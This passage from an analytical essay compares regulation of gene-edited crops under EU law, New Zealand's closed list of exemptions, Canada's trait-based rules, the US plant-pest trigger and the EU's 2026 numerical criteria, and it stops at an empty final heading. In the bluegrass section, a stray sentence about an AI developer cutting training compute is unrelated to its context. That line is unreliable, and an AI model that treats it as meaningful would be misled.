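The precautionary argument rests on experience with each method. Breeders have used induced mutation for almost a century and have produced more than 3,000 crop varieties with it, so harmful effects have had time to appear. If a legislature exempts a method because of such experience, that reason does not apply to methods without it. Jack Heinemann, an expert witness in a New Zealand case, made the related point that regulating by outcome assumes people know as much about the new process as about the old one.

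Yet experience with radiation comes from a crude method, which can cause thousands of mutations at once, few of which breeders examine. Gene editing usually makes far fewer. In October 2018 Sweden asked the Commission whether identical molecular changes should be presumed to carry the same risk, however they were produced. That presumption seems right for a single small mutation, and the Court did not explain why it would be wrong. The Court's remark about rate and quantity is more persuasive for plants with many edits. The European Network of GMO Laboratories expects that breeders could change perhaps several dozen places in a genome at once, a combination that is unlikely to arise by chance.

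The ruling also fits poorly with the harm that brought the farmers to court. Herbicide-tolerant rapeseed can pass its tolerance to weeds whether the breeder used radiation or an enzyme. The applicants recognised this, since they asked France to suspend all herbicide-tolerant varieties produced by mutagenesis, including those made with older methods. After 2018, the Directive was under-inclusive as a guard against that harm because it exempted tolerant rapeseed bred with radiation. It was also over-inclusive because it required full authorisation for products such as an edited tomato with one mutation that already occurs in other tomatoes. Member states could fill the first gap with their own rules, but only country by country.

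The Court's reading is a defensible account of what legislators were cautious about in 2001. It is a much less convincing way to separate dangerous plants from harmless ones, but the Court could not have designed a better one because it was asked to interpret one word in an annex.

### New Zealand's closed list

A New Zealand judge had reached a similar result four years earlier, under a statute that left less room for interpretation. The Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 defines a GMO as an organism whose genes "have been modified by in vitro techniques", unless regulations "expressly" provide otherwise. Regulations from 1998 listed the exceptions, including organisms grown from cell culture after certain chemical or radiation treatments.

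Scion, a forestry research institute, wanted to edit conifers with two early gene-editing tools, zinc finger nucleases and TALEs. It argued that an editing protein works like a chemical mutagen. Germany's regulator had taken a similar position by 2011, saying that plants edited with zinc finger nucleases were not GMOs if the tool entered the cell as a protein or messenger RNA.

Staff at the country's Environmental Protection Authority found that the technique most resembled conventional genetic modification, but its biological results were closest to those of chemical mutagenesis. They first advised that the plants were GMOs, because the law tended to classify organisms by technique. In April 2013 the Authority's committee decided that the plants were exempt, and the Sustainability Council, a charitable trust, appealed.

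In May 2014 Justice Mallon allowed the appeal in *The Sustainability Council of New Zealand Trust v The Environmental Protection Authority*. The main obstacle to reading the list as closed was the word "including", which comes before the listed techniques and normally introduces examples. The Authority argued that sufficiently similar techniques were therefore also exempt. She replied that the law did not specify which similarities mattered, as the staff's two comparisons had shown. The listed techniques had little in common except that they were all in ordinary use when ministers made the regulations. An exemption for anything "sufficiently similar" would also hardly be express. The Act requires officials to be cautious where scientific effects are uncertain, and she thought this too favoured a closed list.

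Mallon's judgment and the EU ruling both treated familiarity as the reason for an exemption. But the European judges used a recital to narrow a general word, whereas Mallon could rely on a statute that required express exceptions. Her reading is easier to defend on the text, even with the awkward "including", because the regulation was badly drafted throughout; she noted that even its brackets were misplaced.

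Drafting mistakes in a closed list of exemptions become part of the law. New Zealand's list mentioned only chemical and radiation treatments that change the number of chromosomes or rearrange them, so the products of some long-accepted chemical treatments were legally GMOs. In 2015 the government sought approval to consult on minor changes (Office of the Minister for the Environment, *Consultation on amendments to regulations prescribing organisms as not genetically modified*). The amended regulations of 2016 exempt mutagenesis by chemical or radiation treatments in use on or before 29 July 1998, an explicit cut-off date of the kind the EU Court would infer two years later.

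Replacing the law has proved harder. In 2024 the government introduced a Gene Technology Bill to relax it. A select committee took evidence in early 2025 and recommended changes that October, according to *Gene technology regulation*, a page from MBIE, the responsible ministry. The governing parties then disagreed about the bill. The NZ Herald reported that the Act Party supported looser rules but opposed a proposed Māori advisory committee, while the leader of New Zealand First urged the government to drop the bill. O'Neill (2026) reported in *Industry observers warn NZ is lagging behind amidst gene-tech indecision* that the plans were still stalled in June 2026, and the parliamentary record in New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* (2026) shows that the bill had got no further than its second reading. Parliament had therefore not yet replaced the definition at issue in the judgment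 about two editing tools twelve years earlier. A separate bill that year, New Zealand Parliament's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill* (2026), aims to simplify applications under the 1996 Act.

### Identical DNA

Anyone enforcing the EU ruling needs to know which plants breeders have edited. For conventional GMOs, official laboratories first screen for a few pieces of foreign DNA that many of these plants share, such as a genetic switch from a plant virus. One test can therefore detect many varieties, including unauthorised ones. Laboratories then use more specific tests to identify the variety.

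Plants with small edits and no foreign DNA have no such common sequence. The laboratories' network concluded in 2023 that when plants have identical DNA sequences, no analytical method can determine whether nature, conventional breeding or editing produced them. The network's findings vary with the kind of change.

| Change in the plant | Can a laboratory detect it? | Can the test identify editing? |
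|---|---|---|
| One DNA letter | Sometimes, if the developer discloses the change | Generally not |
| A few letters | Often, if the developer discloses the change | Difficult in some cases |
| A long insertion or deletion | Yes, if the sequence is known | Only if it creates a sequence unique to that plant |
| An unknown edit | Not with the methods most laboratories use | No |

More sensitive equipment alone would not remove the obstacle for small edits, because plant genomes mutate constantly and databases contain only some of the plants that exist. A laboratory can report that nobody has recorded a certain mutation elsewhere, but it cannot show that no other plant has it. The network warned that such a finding might not be "court-proof".

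In 2022, researchers published a test for Cibus's herbicide-tolerant rapeseed, which differs by a single letter of DNA. When other scientists tried the test, it also reacted to closely similar DNA and could give a positive result for unmodified rapeseed. The network judged the test unfit for official controls. It was also unconvinced by proposals to look for traces that editing leaves elsewhere in the genome, because tissue culture and older breeding methods can leave them too.

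Van der Meer and colleagues argue that if authorities cannot independently verify compliance, legislators probably did not intend the definition to depend on technique alone. Spranger disagrees and accuses some in the industry of neglecting detection methods so that they can call the law unenforceable. More investment could produce better tests for long or unusual edits, but it could not reveal the origin of a mutation that is the same however it arose.

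A law can still work when no test can detect what it regulates. Coffee buyers cannot taste whether a farmer received a fair-trade price, so certifiers rely on records. European seed companies could keep records of how they made each variety for authorities to inspect. Imports are harder to control, because an exporter in a country that does not regulate an edited crop may have no record of the editing to pass on. The network therefore recommends adding other enforcement measures to laboratory tests, and mentions a proposal to search the web by keyword for information on the development and sale of edited plants.

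### Effects on trials and investment

After July 2018 a European breeder needed GMO authorisation to plant even a small trial of an edited crop outdoors. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, asked the Commission in 2019 to study the consequences. According to the Commission's later proposal for new rules, reproduced by EU Monitor, the 2021 study found that the risk assessment was disproportionate or inadequate for some edited plants, that the law would be hard to enforce where no detection method existed, and that applying it to the new techniques did not favour innovation.

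That is evidence of a burden, but it does not measure what the ruling changed. The Commission drew partly on consultations with interested organisations, and companies that want lighter rules have a reason to emphasise lost investment. The law was also unclear before 2018. The Commission had set up a working group on the new breeding techniques in 2007 but had not issued an interpretation, and from 2016 it repeatedly said it was waiting for the Court. A company that avoided Europe in 2019 might also have avoided it in 2017 because of the uncertainty. Applications for field trials of GM plants in the EU had also been falling for years, so a low number after the ruling would not show that the ruling caused it.

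New Zealand gives a rough idea of what such authorisation can cost. Its Ministry for the Environment estimated in a regulatory assessment that approval for one field test would cost an applicant between NZ$0.5 million and NZ$1.3 million. The ministry could not estimate the cost of approval for a full release, because nobody had ever released a GMO in the country. A large seed company that expected a profitable crop could pay that much for a field test, but a university group with an edited apple probably could not.

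## Crop rules based on the product in Canada and the United States

Canada regulates new crops mainly by their traits, so a breeder may need no authorisation for an edited crop. Canada can, however, require approval for a herbicide-tolerant crop produced with mutagenic chemicals, a method that the European Union exempts. In the United States, the main rule for engineered crops has depended on where a plant's new DNA came from for most of the time since 1987, although commentators often call the US system product-based too.

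### How Canada judges novelty

Under Part V of Canada's Seeds Regulations, in force since December 1996, anyone who wants to release a "plant with novel traits" must first get authorisation from the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA). In guidance to breeders, CFIA (2009) limited this category to plants that meet both of two tests. Someone must have intentionally given the plant, "regardless of method", a trait that is new to cultivated populations of the species in Canada. The plant must also have the potential for a significant negative effect on the environment.

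The first test has a cut-off date, like New Zealand's list of exempt treatments, but the date applies to traits instead of methods. A trait is not new if Canadians were already growing plants of that species with the trait before December 1996, or if the agency has since authorised it in that species. A trait that a breeder revives from an heirloom variety grown in Canada before that date therefore does not count as new.

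Traits that vary by degree are harder to classify, and the agency declined to set a general numerical threshold for them. It said that a 20 per cent increase in yield might not matter to the environment, whereas a 20 per cent increase in herbicide tolerance could require farmers to manage their weeds differently.

For the second test, the breeder compares the plant with a similar one already grown in Canada. She considers whether it is more likely to become a weed, and whether it could produce troublesome hybrids by crossing with relatives, harbour pests, harm other organisms, or reduce biodiversity in some other way. She must contact the agency if she finds a difference on any of these points. Otherwise, she need not tell anyone, though the agency can later demand her reasons.

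### A canola that needed approval without foreign DNA

In 1995, Canadian regulators approved three lines of canola, a type of rapeseed, from the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred under guidelines that already contained the five points of comparison. According to CFIA's *Determination of Environmental Safety of Pioneer Hi-Bred International Inc.'s Imidazolinone-Tolerant Canola*, the company's breeders treated immature pollen grains in a dish with a chemical that causes mutations, then grew them in a medium containing an imidazolinone herbicide, so that only tolerant cells survived. They raised plants from the survivors and crossed them with ordinary canola.

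Imidazolinones kill plants by blocking an enzyme that makes essential amino acids. In the mutant that Pioneer examined most closely, a single changed amino acid in this enzyme stopped the herbicide from working. The plants contained no DNA from another species, but canola was not naturally tolerant to these herbicides, so the trait was new.

Pioneer submitted field data from 21 locations showing that yield, flowering time and disease resistance were within canola's normal range. The regulators accepted that the tolerance could spread to a related plant, *Brassica rapa*, which is both a crop and an occasional weed. They reasoned that the tolerance would help a weed only where farmers sprayed imidazolinones, and that farmers could still control it with other herbicides or machinery. They also noted a longer-term concern that stray canola plants might accumulate tolerance to several herbicides.

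The French farmers who went to court in 2015 had similar fears about rapeseed bred by mutagenesis. Canadian regulators had considered those risks in 1995 because their rules defined the category by the plant's trait. They approved the canola anyway, so the definition ensured only that they assessed the risks.

Another canola illustrates how little the breeding method matters to this system. CFIA (2013) authorised Cibus's canola 5715, which has a one-letter DNA mutation in each of two genes and tolerates herbicides that block the same enzyme. Cibus had used a form of gene editing in which a short piece of synthetic DNA is meant to change a chosen letter. In its decision document, the agency now attributes the new mutation to a spontaneous change while the cells were growing in a dish.

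In *Request for information regarding changes made to DD 2013-100* (2020), the Canadian Biotechnology Action Network, a campaign group, asked the agency why it had removed references to the editing method. According to Inf'OGM's *The Canadian government comes to the rescue of Cibus*, the agency had first described a spontaneous mutation as possible and then, in July 2020, as certain. The agency replied that it had clarified how Cibus developed the plant. Whether the mutation was spontaneous or came from editing could determine whether the seed needs GMO authorisation in Europe, but in Canada the new herbicide tolerance was enough to require an assessment either way.

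### What the new guidance changed for edited plants

Health Canada, which assesses novel foods, issued guidance in 2022 to address gaps on gene editing, according to FDLI's *Gene-Edited Plants Get Lighter Regulatory Touch in New Health Canada Guidance* (2022). A food from a new plant variety is not novel if the breeder's change meets five conditions. The change must not leave foreign DNA in the plant, make a protein more like a known allergen or toxin, raise existing allergens or toxins above their documented range, alter key nutrients, or change how people use the plant as food.

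The food inspection agency followed in May 2023 with guidance on releasing seed. In explaining its reasons, CFIA (2023) said two kinds of plant always need authorisation: those containing foreign DNA and those with a new, commercially viable herbicide tolerance. Breeders must still notify the agency of any other new trait that could significantly harm the environment. Gene editing alone does not require authorisation. The agency argued that editing can produce the same genetic changes as conventional breeding, generally with fewer unintended effects, and found no inherent risk that would justify assessing every edited plant.

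An edited canola that tolerates a new herbicide therefore needs approval, while one that holds its seeds better at harvest probably does not. The agency applies the same rule to plants bred by older methods. By 2023 it had assessed more than 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, including over 25 that breeders had developed conventionally.

The rule on foreign DNA fits awkwardly with a definition that applies "regardless of method". It is an outcome definition in form, because foreign DNA is a property of the finished plant and laboratories can often find it. But the rule depends on where the plant's DNA came from instead of how the plant behaves, and it can require authorisation for only one of two plants with the same trait. The agency explained that, after more than 25 years of assessing plants with foreign DNA, it does not consider them equivalent to conventional ones. This is a weak reason,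 because the agency authorises such a plant only when the applicant has shown that it is as safe for the environment as its conventional counterpart. The better argument for the rule is that breeders can easily tell whether it applies.

In 2023, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) had a stronger reason to assess every new herbicide tolerance, because it required a plan to delay the development of resistant weeds as a condition of approval. CFIA's *Assessment Criteria for Determining Environmental Safety of Plants with Novel Traits* (1994), as revised in May 2026, does not routinely require a plan, but the agency may request one if the plant is weedier or could cross with troublesome relatives. The agency also promises to decide within 60 days on herbicide-tolerant plants without foreign DNA if it has already published a description of the species' biology. If another breeder later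 produces the same mutation in the same species, the original authorisation normally covers the new plant too.

Critics object mainly to developers applying the definition themselves. Canada's National Farmers Union pointed out in its submission on the draft guidance (NFU, 2021) that an edited plant would be exempt when its developer decided that it had none of the listed harmful effects. According to Country Guide's *Gene-edited crops clear CFIA’s regulatory bar*, organic growers also worry about depending on seed companies to disclose their methods, because the growers' buyers regard edited crops as genetically modified.

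CFIA's *Determination of the Safety of BASF's Imidazolinone-Tolerant CLEARFIELD™ Durum Wheat Event DW1* (2006) reports the agency's assessment of a wheat in which BASF had used chemicals to change one amino acid, and which BASF did not intend to be grown in Canada. By contrast, CBAN's *GM Wheat Update* (2024) reports that an edited wheat was growing in a Canadian field trial missing from the agency's list of regulated trials. Treating the two wheats differently makes sense if herbicide tolerance is the harm of concern. But when a breeder does not have to report a plant, outsiders cannot check the breeder's judgement about it.

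### America's plant-pest trigger

The United States chose in 1986 to regulate biotechnology under existing statutes. The White House's Coordinated Framework divided the work among the Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) was responsible within the Department of Agriculture, and it had powers over plant pests, which are organisms that can injure plants or cause disease in them. Its 1987 rule, 7 CFR part 340, therefore had to connect engineered crops with pests.

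USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) sets out the test, which is in force again. A genetically engineered organism is a "regulated article" if a plant pest supplied the new DNA, received it or helped carry it into the cell. It is also regulated if the head of APHIS has reason to believe it is itself a plant pest.

In 1987 this test covered most engineered plants. Researchers usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by transferring some of its DNA into their cells. They replaced the tumour genes with a useful gene. Many also added a genetic switch from a virus that infects cauliflowers. A soybean made this way does not give other plants tumours, but APHIS presumed that it posed a pest risk until the developer showed otherwise.

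The trigger therefore depended on technique in two ways, since the developer had to have used both genetic engineering and material from a pest. APHIS examined the plant itself only after both conditions were met. The developer needed a permit to move the plant between states or grow it outdoors, although from 1993 notifying APHIS was enough if the plant met certain standards. To end this oversight, the developer could petition for "nonregulated status" and submit extensive data on pest risk.

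### The bluegrass and the mushroom

Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, developed a Kentucky bluegrass that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. It inserted DNA from other plants, including rice and thale cress, using a gene gun, which fires tiny DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells. In July 2011 the US Department of Agriculture told Scotts that the grass was not a regulated article, because none of its new DNA came from a plant pest. The department also declined a request from advocacy groups to list such bluegrass as a noxious weed.

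Scotts had already tested a creeping bentgrass that tolerated glyphosate. The department regulated that grass because it contained DNA from plant pests. In 2004, researchers reported that pollen from an Oregon trial had carried the tolerance gene to plants as far as 21 kilometres away. The bluegrass was also a perennial that tolerated glyphosate, but it avoided the permit system because it was made without plant pest DNA. Unlike an AI developer who cuts training compute, Scotts did not have to accept a less capable product.

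Other developers sent the department similar enquiries, and its replies became known as "Am I Regulated?" letters. In April 2016 the department answered Yinong Yang of Pennsylvania State University, who had used gene editing to delete a few DNA letters from a mushroom gene that contributes to browning. The mushroom contained no plant-pest DNA, so it fell outside the rule for the same reason as the bluegrass, although only the herbicide-tolerant grass could become a difficult weed. *Nature* reported that month that about thirty engineered organisms had bypassed the department's system in five years.

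By 2017 APHIS thought its definition covered both too much and too little. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), APHIS warned in a proposed rule that harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if developers did not use a pest to make them. Developers were also engineering a wider range of traits and sometimes working with species that were already weedy.

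### The SECURE rule

APHIS began to reconsider part 340 in 2004. It proposed a new rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another in January 2017 and withdrew it that November, citing concerns about innovation and regulatory uncertainty. Both proposals would have let APHIS consider whether an engineered plant might become a noxious weed, as well as whether it posed a pest risk.

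The final rule of May 2020, known as SECURE, omitted the noxious-weed trigger. It did remove the dependence on plant-pest DNA, and directed attention to the plant's new trait and to how that trait works. It still applied only to genetically engineered organisms, and exempted three groups of plants:

- plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also produce, such as the substitution of a single DNA letter;
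- plants with a combination of species, trait and biochemical mechanism that APHIS had already found not to pose a pest risk;
- plants that it had already cleared in an "Am I Regulated?" letter.

Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, but they routinely asked APHIS to confirm it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture*. By late 2024, at least 99 new plants had entered the market or could enter it under the exemptions.

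| Plant | Canada since 2023 | US rule of 1987, now restored | SECURE, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canola made tolerant to a new herbicide with chemicals | Needs authorisation | Not covered | Not covered |
| Canola with the same one-letter change, made by editing | Needs authorisation | Not covered if no plant pest was involved | Exempt |
| Crop with one gene disabled by editing and no foreign DNA | No authorisation unless it could harm the environment | Not covered if no plant pest was involved | Usually exempt |
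| Grass with a tolerance gene from another plant, inserted by gene gun | Needs authorisation | Not covered | Covered unless APHIS had cleared that combination |
| Maize with a bacterial insect-killing gene, inserted with *Agrobacterium* | Needs authorisation | Covered until a petition succeeds | Covered unless APHIS had cleared that combination |

### Why a judge struck the rule down

The National Family Farm Coalition and other groups sued, arguing that SECURE left developers to regulate themselves. In *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack*, decided on 2 December 2024, Judge James Donato set the whole rule aside for two reasons.

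The first concerned weeds. He accepted that Congress did not require APHIS to use its noxious-weed powers in part 340. But APHIS had argued for years that it needed to do so, partly because its separate weed rules list whole species or other botanical groups and so cannot easily single out an engineered plant with harmless relatives. SECURE kept those weed rules without addressing the problems APHIS had described.

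The second concerned the exemption for changes that conventional breeding could produce. APHIS had relied on a 1989 report in which the National Research Council considered the risks of conventionally bred plants manageable. In a 2002 study, the National Academy of Sciences rejected the assumption that all such plants have acceptable risks, and APHIS had not responded on this point. Donato held that APHIS had to explain its position. He did not hold that the exemption was scientifically wrong, and he left the agency free to reach the same result with better reasons.

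The judge upheld the exemption for familiar combinations of plant, trait and mechanism. APHIS had acknowledged the 2002 study's contrary view on such combinations and answered it with thirty years of its own assessments. The judgment therefore did not require American law to focus on technique.

The 2002 study is also poor support for the restored rule. If regulators should not assume that conventionally bred crops are safe, the natural response is to examine the risky ones, as Canada does with herbicide-tolerant canola. Part 340 has never covered conventionally bred crops. The old rule also has no noxious-weed trigger, so restoring it reopened the gap that Scotts had used. The groups that sued gained more oversight of many engineered plants but lost oversight of those developed without plant pests.

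Donato cancelled the rule only from the date of his order, because undoing earlier releases seemed "an invitation to chaos". APHIS (2024) confirmed that its existing permits and exemption letters remained valid. Two plants with the same edit could therefore have different regulatory statuses if one developer had obtained an exemption letter in November 2024 and the other applied in January 2025.

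### The old rule in 2026

Developers have returned to the petition process. *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a decision announced in October, and *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a petition announced in November.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that APHIS planned to publish an interim final rule, "Regaining Lost Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology", that year. In May the department instead asked the public for information. It suggested moving engineered organisms from part 340 to part 330, its general rules on plant pests, and asked whether it should keep distinguishing them from conventional organisms. Comments closed on 15 June, and the department does not appear to have proposed a new rule by early December.

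Part 330 would bring the United States closer to an outcome definition, since it applies to organisms that actually are plant pests. But few crops injure other plants as pests do, so an engineered crop that was likely to become a weed might fall outside the pest rules. The department would still have to solve the problem that Donato identified in its weed rules.

### Does the process carry information about risk?

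The scientific case for judging the product goes back to two American reports. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 1987 that organisms made with recombinant DNA pose the same kinds of risk as other organisms, and that regulators should consider the organism and the environment it will enter. The National Research Council's 1989 report on field testing agreed that the product should be the main basis for decisions. It added that knowing the process helps in understanding the product but does not show how much oversight the product needs.

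Jennifer Kuzma, who studies biotechnology policy at North Carolina State University, argues that the process used to make a plant can provide information about risk. Breeding methods differ in the mistakes they tend to cause. A gene gun, for example, can insert broken or repeated copies of a gene, and an editing enzyme sometimes cuts DNA at places that resemble its target. A regulator who knows the method knows which faults to look for. This is all consistent with the 1989 report, so the disagreement is over whether regulators should also use the method to decide which plants to examine.

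The 2002 study found that genetic engineering introduces no new categories of risk compared with conventional breeding. But it still called engineering "both a useful and justifiable regulatory trigger", because it found no scientific basis for excluding any engineered crop before an initial review. The department replied in 2026 that decades of assessments had revealed no distinct set of risks. Those assessments are good evidence about familiar crops and traits, but weaker evidence about the weedier species and unusual traits that worried APHIS in 2017.

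Kuzma also argues that the choice between process and product doesn't accurately describe real systems, and the Canadian and American rules support her. Canada's definition is based on traits but includes a rule about foreign DNA. The American system, despite its reputation for regulating by product, used plant-pest DNA to decide which plants to examine and then judged each plant by its properties. European law also uses technique to decide which organisms to examine, then assesses each one.

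Much of the dispute is about who must examine a plant first. If a rule applies to a technique, a regulator does this, whereas a rule that applies to the product depends on someone recognising a new or dangerous trait. Canada relies on the breeder, who knows the plant best but has a financial interest in finding nothing to report.

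## Numerical criteria in the European gene-editing regulation of 2026

The EU Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops needed full GMO authorisation. Eight years later, in June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council exempted many of them by adopting Regulation 2026/1388, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. The European Commission says edited plants remain under the old rules until then.

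The Regulation divides the plants within its scope into two categories. Category 1 plants are exempt from GMO law once an authority has verified their status. All others are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GMO label. To qualify for category 1, a plant must come from an eligible technique, its DNA changes must stay within certain limits, and its breeder must not have intended to give it either of two listed traits.

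### Eligible techniques

The Regulation covers only plants produced by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at chosen places, as most gene editing does. Cisgenesis inserts genetic material from the "gene pool for conventional breeding", which means the species itself and any species breeders can cross with it, even if the cross needs laboratory help. Maize with a bacterial gene does not qualify and stays under the 2001 Directive. Yinong Yang's edited mushroom would not qualify either, because legislators thought too little was known about edited fungi, animals and microorganisms to include them.

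Plants from random mutagenesis are also outside the Regulation, but they remain exempt from GMO law, however many mutations they contain.

Only the released plant has to meet the criteria, so a breeder may temporarily insert a foreign gene for the editing enzyme if no foreign DNA remains in that plant. Under Advocate General Bobek's reading of the old exemption, this temporary insertion could have disqualified the plant.

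### Limits on the DNA changes

Annex I sets three limits for targeted mutagenesis:

- an insertion or substitution may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA;
- a deletion may have any length;
- a protein-coding sequence may contain at most three changes, not counting those in introns (stretches that the cell cuts out before making the protein) or in regulatory sequences.

Under the separate conditions for cisgenesis, a breeder may insert a continuous stretch of DNA of any length from the gene pool, or replace some of the plant's own DNA with it. The breeder may also reverse or move a continuous stretch of the plant's own DNA. These changes must not interrupt one of the plant's genes, unless the resulting combination of sequences already occurs in the gene pool. This restriction is meant to exclude genes assembled from rearranged pieces, which can pose new hazards. The 2023 draft,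 which *Genome-Editing Products Line up for the Market* reproduces, generally required breeders to target insertions to a chosen place in the genome. The final text omits that requirement, so a potato with a wild relative's resistance gene inserted at a random place could qualify.

Suppose a breeder inserts 18 nucleotides of new sequence into the coding part of a tomato gene, which is within the limit of 20. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three, so the protein would normally gain six amino acids. An insertion of 21 nucleotides would add seven amino acids and exceed the limit, unless the sequence came from the gene pool and met the conditions for cisgenesis. An insertion of exactly 20 nucleotides is allowed, although it would change how the cell reads the rest of the coding sequence and would often disable the protein.

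Annex I also limits the total number of changes, from both techniques together, to 20 "per monoploid genome", meaning per basic set of chromosomes. Under recital 17, the limit for the whole plant should be "proportionate to the number of genome copies". A tomato plant has two sets of chromosomes and bread wheat has six, so the natural reading is that the limit is 40 changes for a tomato and 120 for bread wheat.

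Neither the annex nor the recital specifies how to count an edit that appears on both copies of a chromosome. Breeders often want both copies to match so that the trait breeds true. If each copy counts separately, a tomato can have only 20 different edits of this kind and bread wheat 60. If a matching pair counts once, the limits are 40 and 120.

No official guidance has settled the point. The European Commission plans to adopt rules in early 2028 on how breeders must show that they meet the criteria, according to its *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) must publish more detailed guidance by July 2028.

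### Two excluded traits

A plant that meets every numerical limit still falls into category 2 if its breeder intended to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. Legislators were concerned that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and that insecticidal plants can harm pollinators.

This exclusion is defined by both outcome and purpose, because it applies only to traits "intended to be conveyed by the genetic modifications". The breeder must declare that she intended neither trait and supply scientific evidence connecting her edits with the traits she did intend. Under this wording, herbicide tolerance that arose as an unexpected side effect would not exclude a plant.

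The rules for herbicide-tolerant plants still depend on the breeding method. Rapeseed edited at a single DNA letter to survive a herbicide needs authorisation as a category 2 plant, while rapeseed with the same change obtained by treating seeds with a long-established chemical mutagen is exempt from EU GMO law. Yet according to recital 19, the danger of resistant weeds arises "regardless of the breeding technique".

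| Plant | Status from July 2028 | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato with one new 18-nucleotide insertion | Category 1 | Within every limit |
| Tomato with one new 21-nucleotide insertion | Category 2 | Insertion too long |
| Tomato with 50 small changes, counting each copy | Category 2 | More than 40 changes |
| Bread wheat with 50 small changes, counting each copy | Category 1 if no gene has too many | Fewer than 120 changes |
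| Rapeseed edited to tolerate a herbicide | Category 2 | Excluded trait |
| Rapeseed with the same trait from chemical mutagenesis | Exempt from EU GMO law | Older technique |
| Maize with a bacterial insect-killing gene | Full GMO rules of 2001 | DNA from outside the gene pool |

### Where the numbers came from

The Commission explained its draft limits in *Rationale for the equivalence criteria in Annex I* (2023). Its staff reviewed 90 publications to find out what kinds of mutation arise naturally or through conventional breeding, how large they are and how many a single plant contains. They counted random mutagenesis as conventional breeding.

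Insertions of random sequence were usually shorter than ten nucleotides but sometimes reached about fifty. The limit of 20 also reflects an estimate by the Commission's research centre that a random sequence becomes unique in various crops at between 19 and 21 nucleotides. The number of possible sequences quadruples with each added nucleotide, so a longer sequence is less likely to exist already in a plant's genome. Staff applied the same limit to substitutions because a substitution amounts to a deletion followed by an insertion. They set no limit for deletions because radiation can remove several hundred thousand nucleotides at once.

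The review found that plants typically had 30 to 100 mutations after random mutagenesis. The Commission chose a lower figure, 20 changes per plant, because conventional breeders have difficulty combining many particular mutations. Its example was low-gluten wheat, which required so many specific mutations that conventional methods had failed to produce it.

The final cap is higher and would probably admit that wheat. Researchers had edited up to 35 of the 45 wheat genes for one group of gluten proteins. One edit to each of the two copies of 35 genes would make 70 changes, well above the draft cap but below the final cap of 120. If the cap is meant to exclude plants that conventional breeders could not produce, it no longer excludes the Commission's own example.

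A fixed cap per plant would have favoured diploid crops, which is still a good reason to take ploidy into account. Wheat has three related sub-genomes, and a breeder often has to change the same gene in all of them to obtain a trait (CPM Magazine, 2018). But conventional breeders are much less likely to obtain matching mutations in all three, which is a reason not to raise the cap for wheat.

Critics disagreed about whether the draft was too strict or too lenient. *Proposed EU NGT legislation in light of plant genetic variation* concluded that conventional breeding and mutagenesis can produce larger and more frequent changes than the draft allowed, and that natural variation increases with genome size. The final cap depends on the number of chromosome sets, so two diploid crops have the same limit even if one has a genome many times larger than the other's. *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome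 Constraints in Plant Breeding* found no scientific justification for the number 20 and argued that the location of a change matters at least as much as its type and extent.

### ANSES, EFSA and the question of risk

ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, raised the most detailed objections to the draft in its *analyse scientifique de l'annexe I de la proposition de règlement* (2023). It argued that an insertion's length does not predict its effect. Some sequences that switch genes on or off are shorter than 20 nucleotides, so a very small insertion can change how a plant works.

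ANSES also criticised the comparison with random mutagenesis. The number of mutations depends on the dose of radiation or chemicals, and breeders later remove many unwanted ones by crossing and selection, which they might not do after editing. A small number of changes also does not guarantee that conventional breeders could have made them. Researchers who wanted a tomato with more GABA, a compound found in the fruit, had to place a stop signal at an exact point in one gene. An earlier search of 4,588 mutated tomato lines had found only two mutations in that gene, neither in a suitable place. The edited tomato needed only one change, so it would easily have met the draft's numerical limit.

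The agency's working group found no scientific justification for assuming that plants with similar types, sizes and numbers of changes carry similar risks (conclusions translated as *scientific analysis of Annex I to the proposal for a Regulation*, 2024). It wanted the criteria to take account of a plant's characteristics and possible risks.

The European Parliament asked EFSA to respond. In *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*, EFSA's expert panel (Mullins, Bresson and colleagues, 2024) agreed that the size of a change does not show its effect, but pointed out that this is equally true of mutations in conventional crops. The panel said the criteria are "not meant to define levels of risk" but to identify plants equivalent to conventional ones. It called the cap of 20 a conservative risk management decision, because each new maize plant has 20 to 30 spontaneous mutations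 and random mutagenesis produces at least a thousand times as many.

The maize figure uses the highest mutation rate the panel cited. At the lowest rate, which is a hundred times lower, most maize plants would have no new mutation. The comparison with random mutagenesis is stronger, since even its lowest rate would give hundreds of mutations.

EFSA's distinction between equivalence and risk is less convincing. Category 1 plants avoid a GMO risk assessment, and recital 16 justifies this partly by saying that "their risks are comparable" to those of conventional plants. The numbers therefore serve as a proxy for risk, whatever their drafters intended. A better argument is Mullins and colleagues' finding that editing adds no hazards beyond those of conventional breeding, including random mutagenesis. If that is right, it is inconsistent to assess an edited plant but not a conventional plant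 with the same changes. This supports treating matching plants equally, but it does not show that 20 changes chosen by a breeder are as safe as 20 random ones.

### Does the breeding method still matter?

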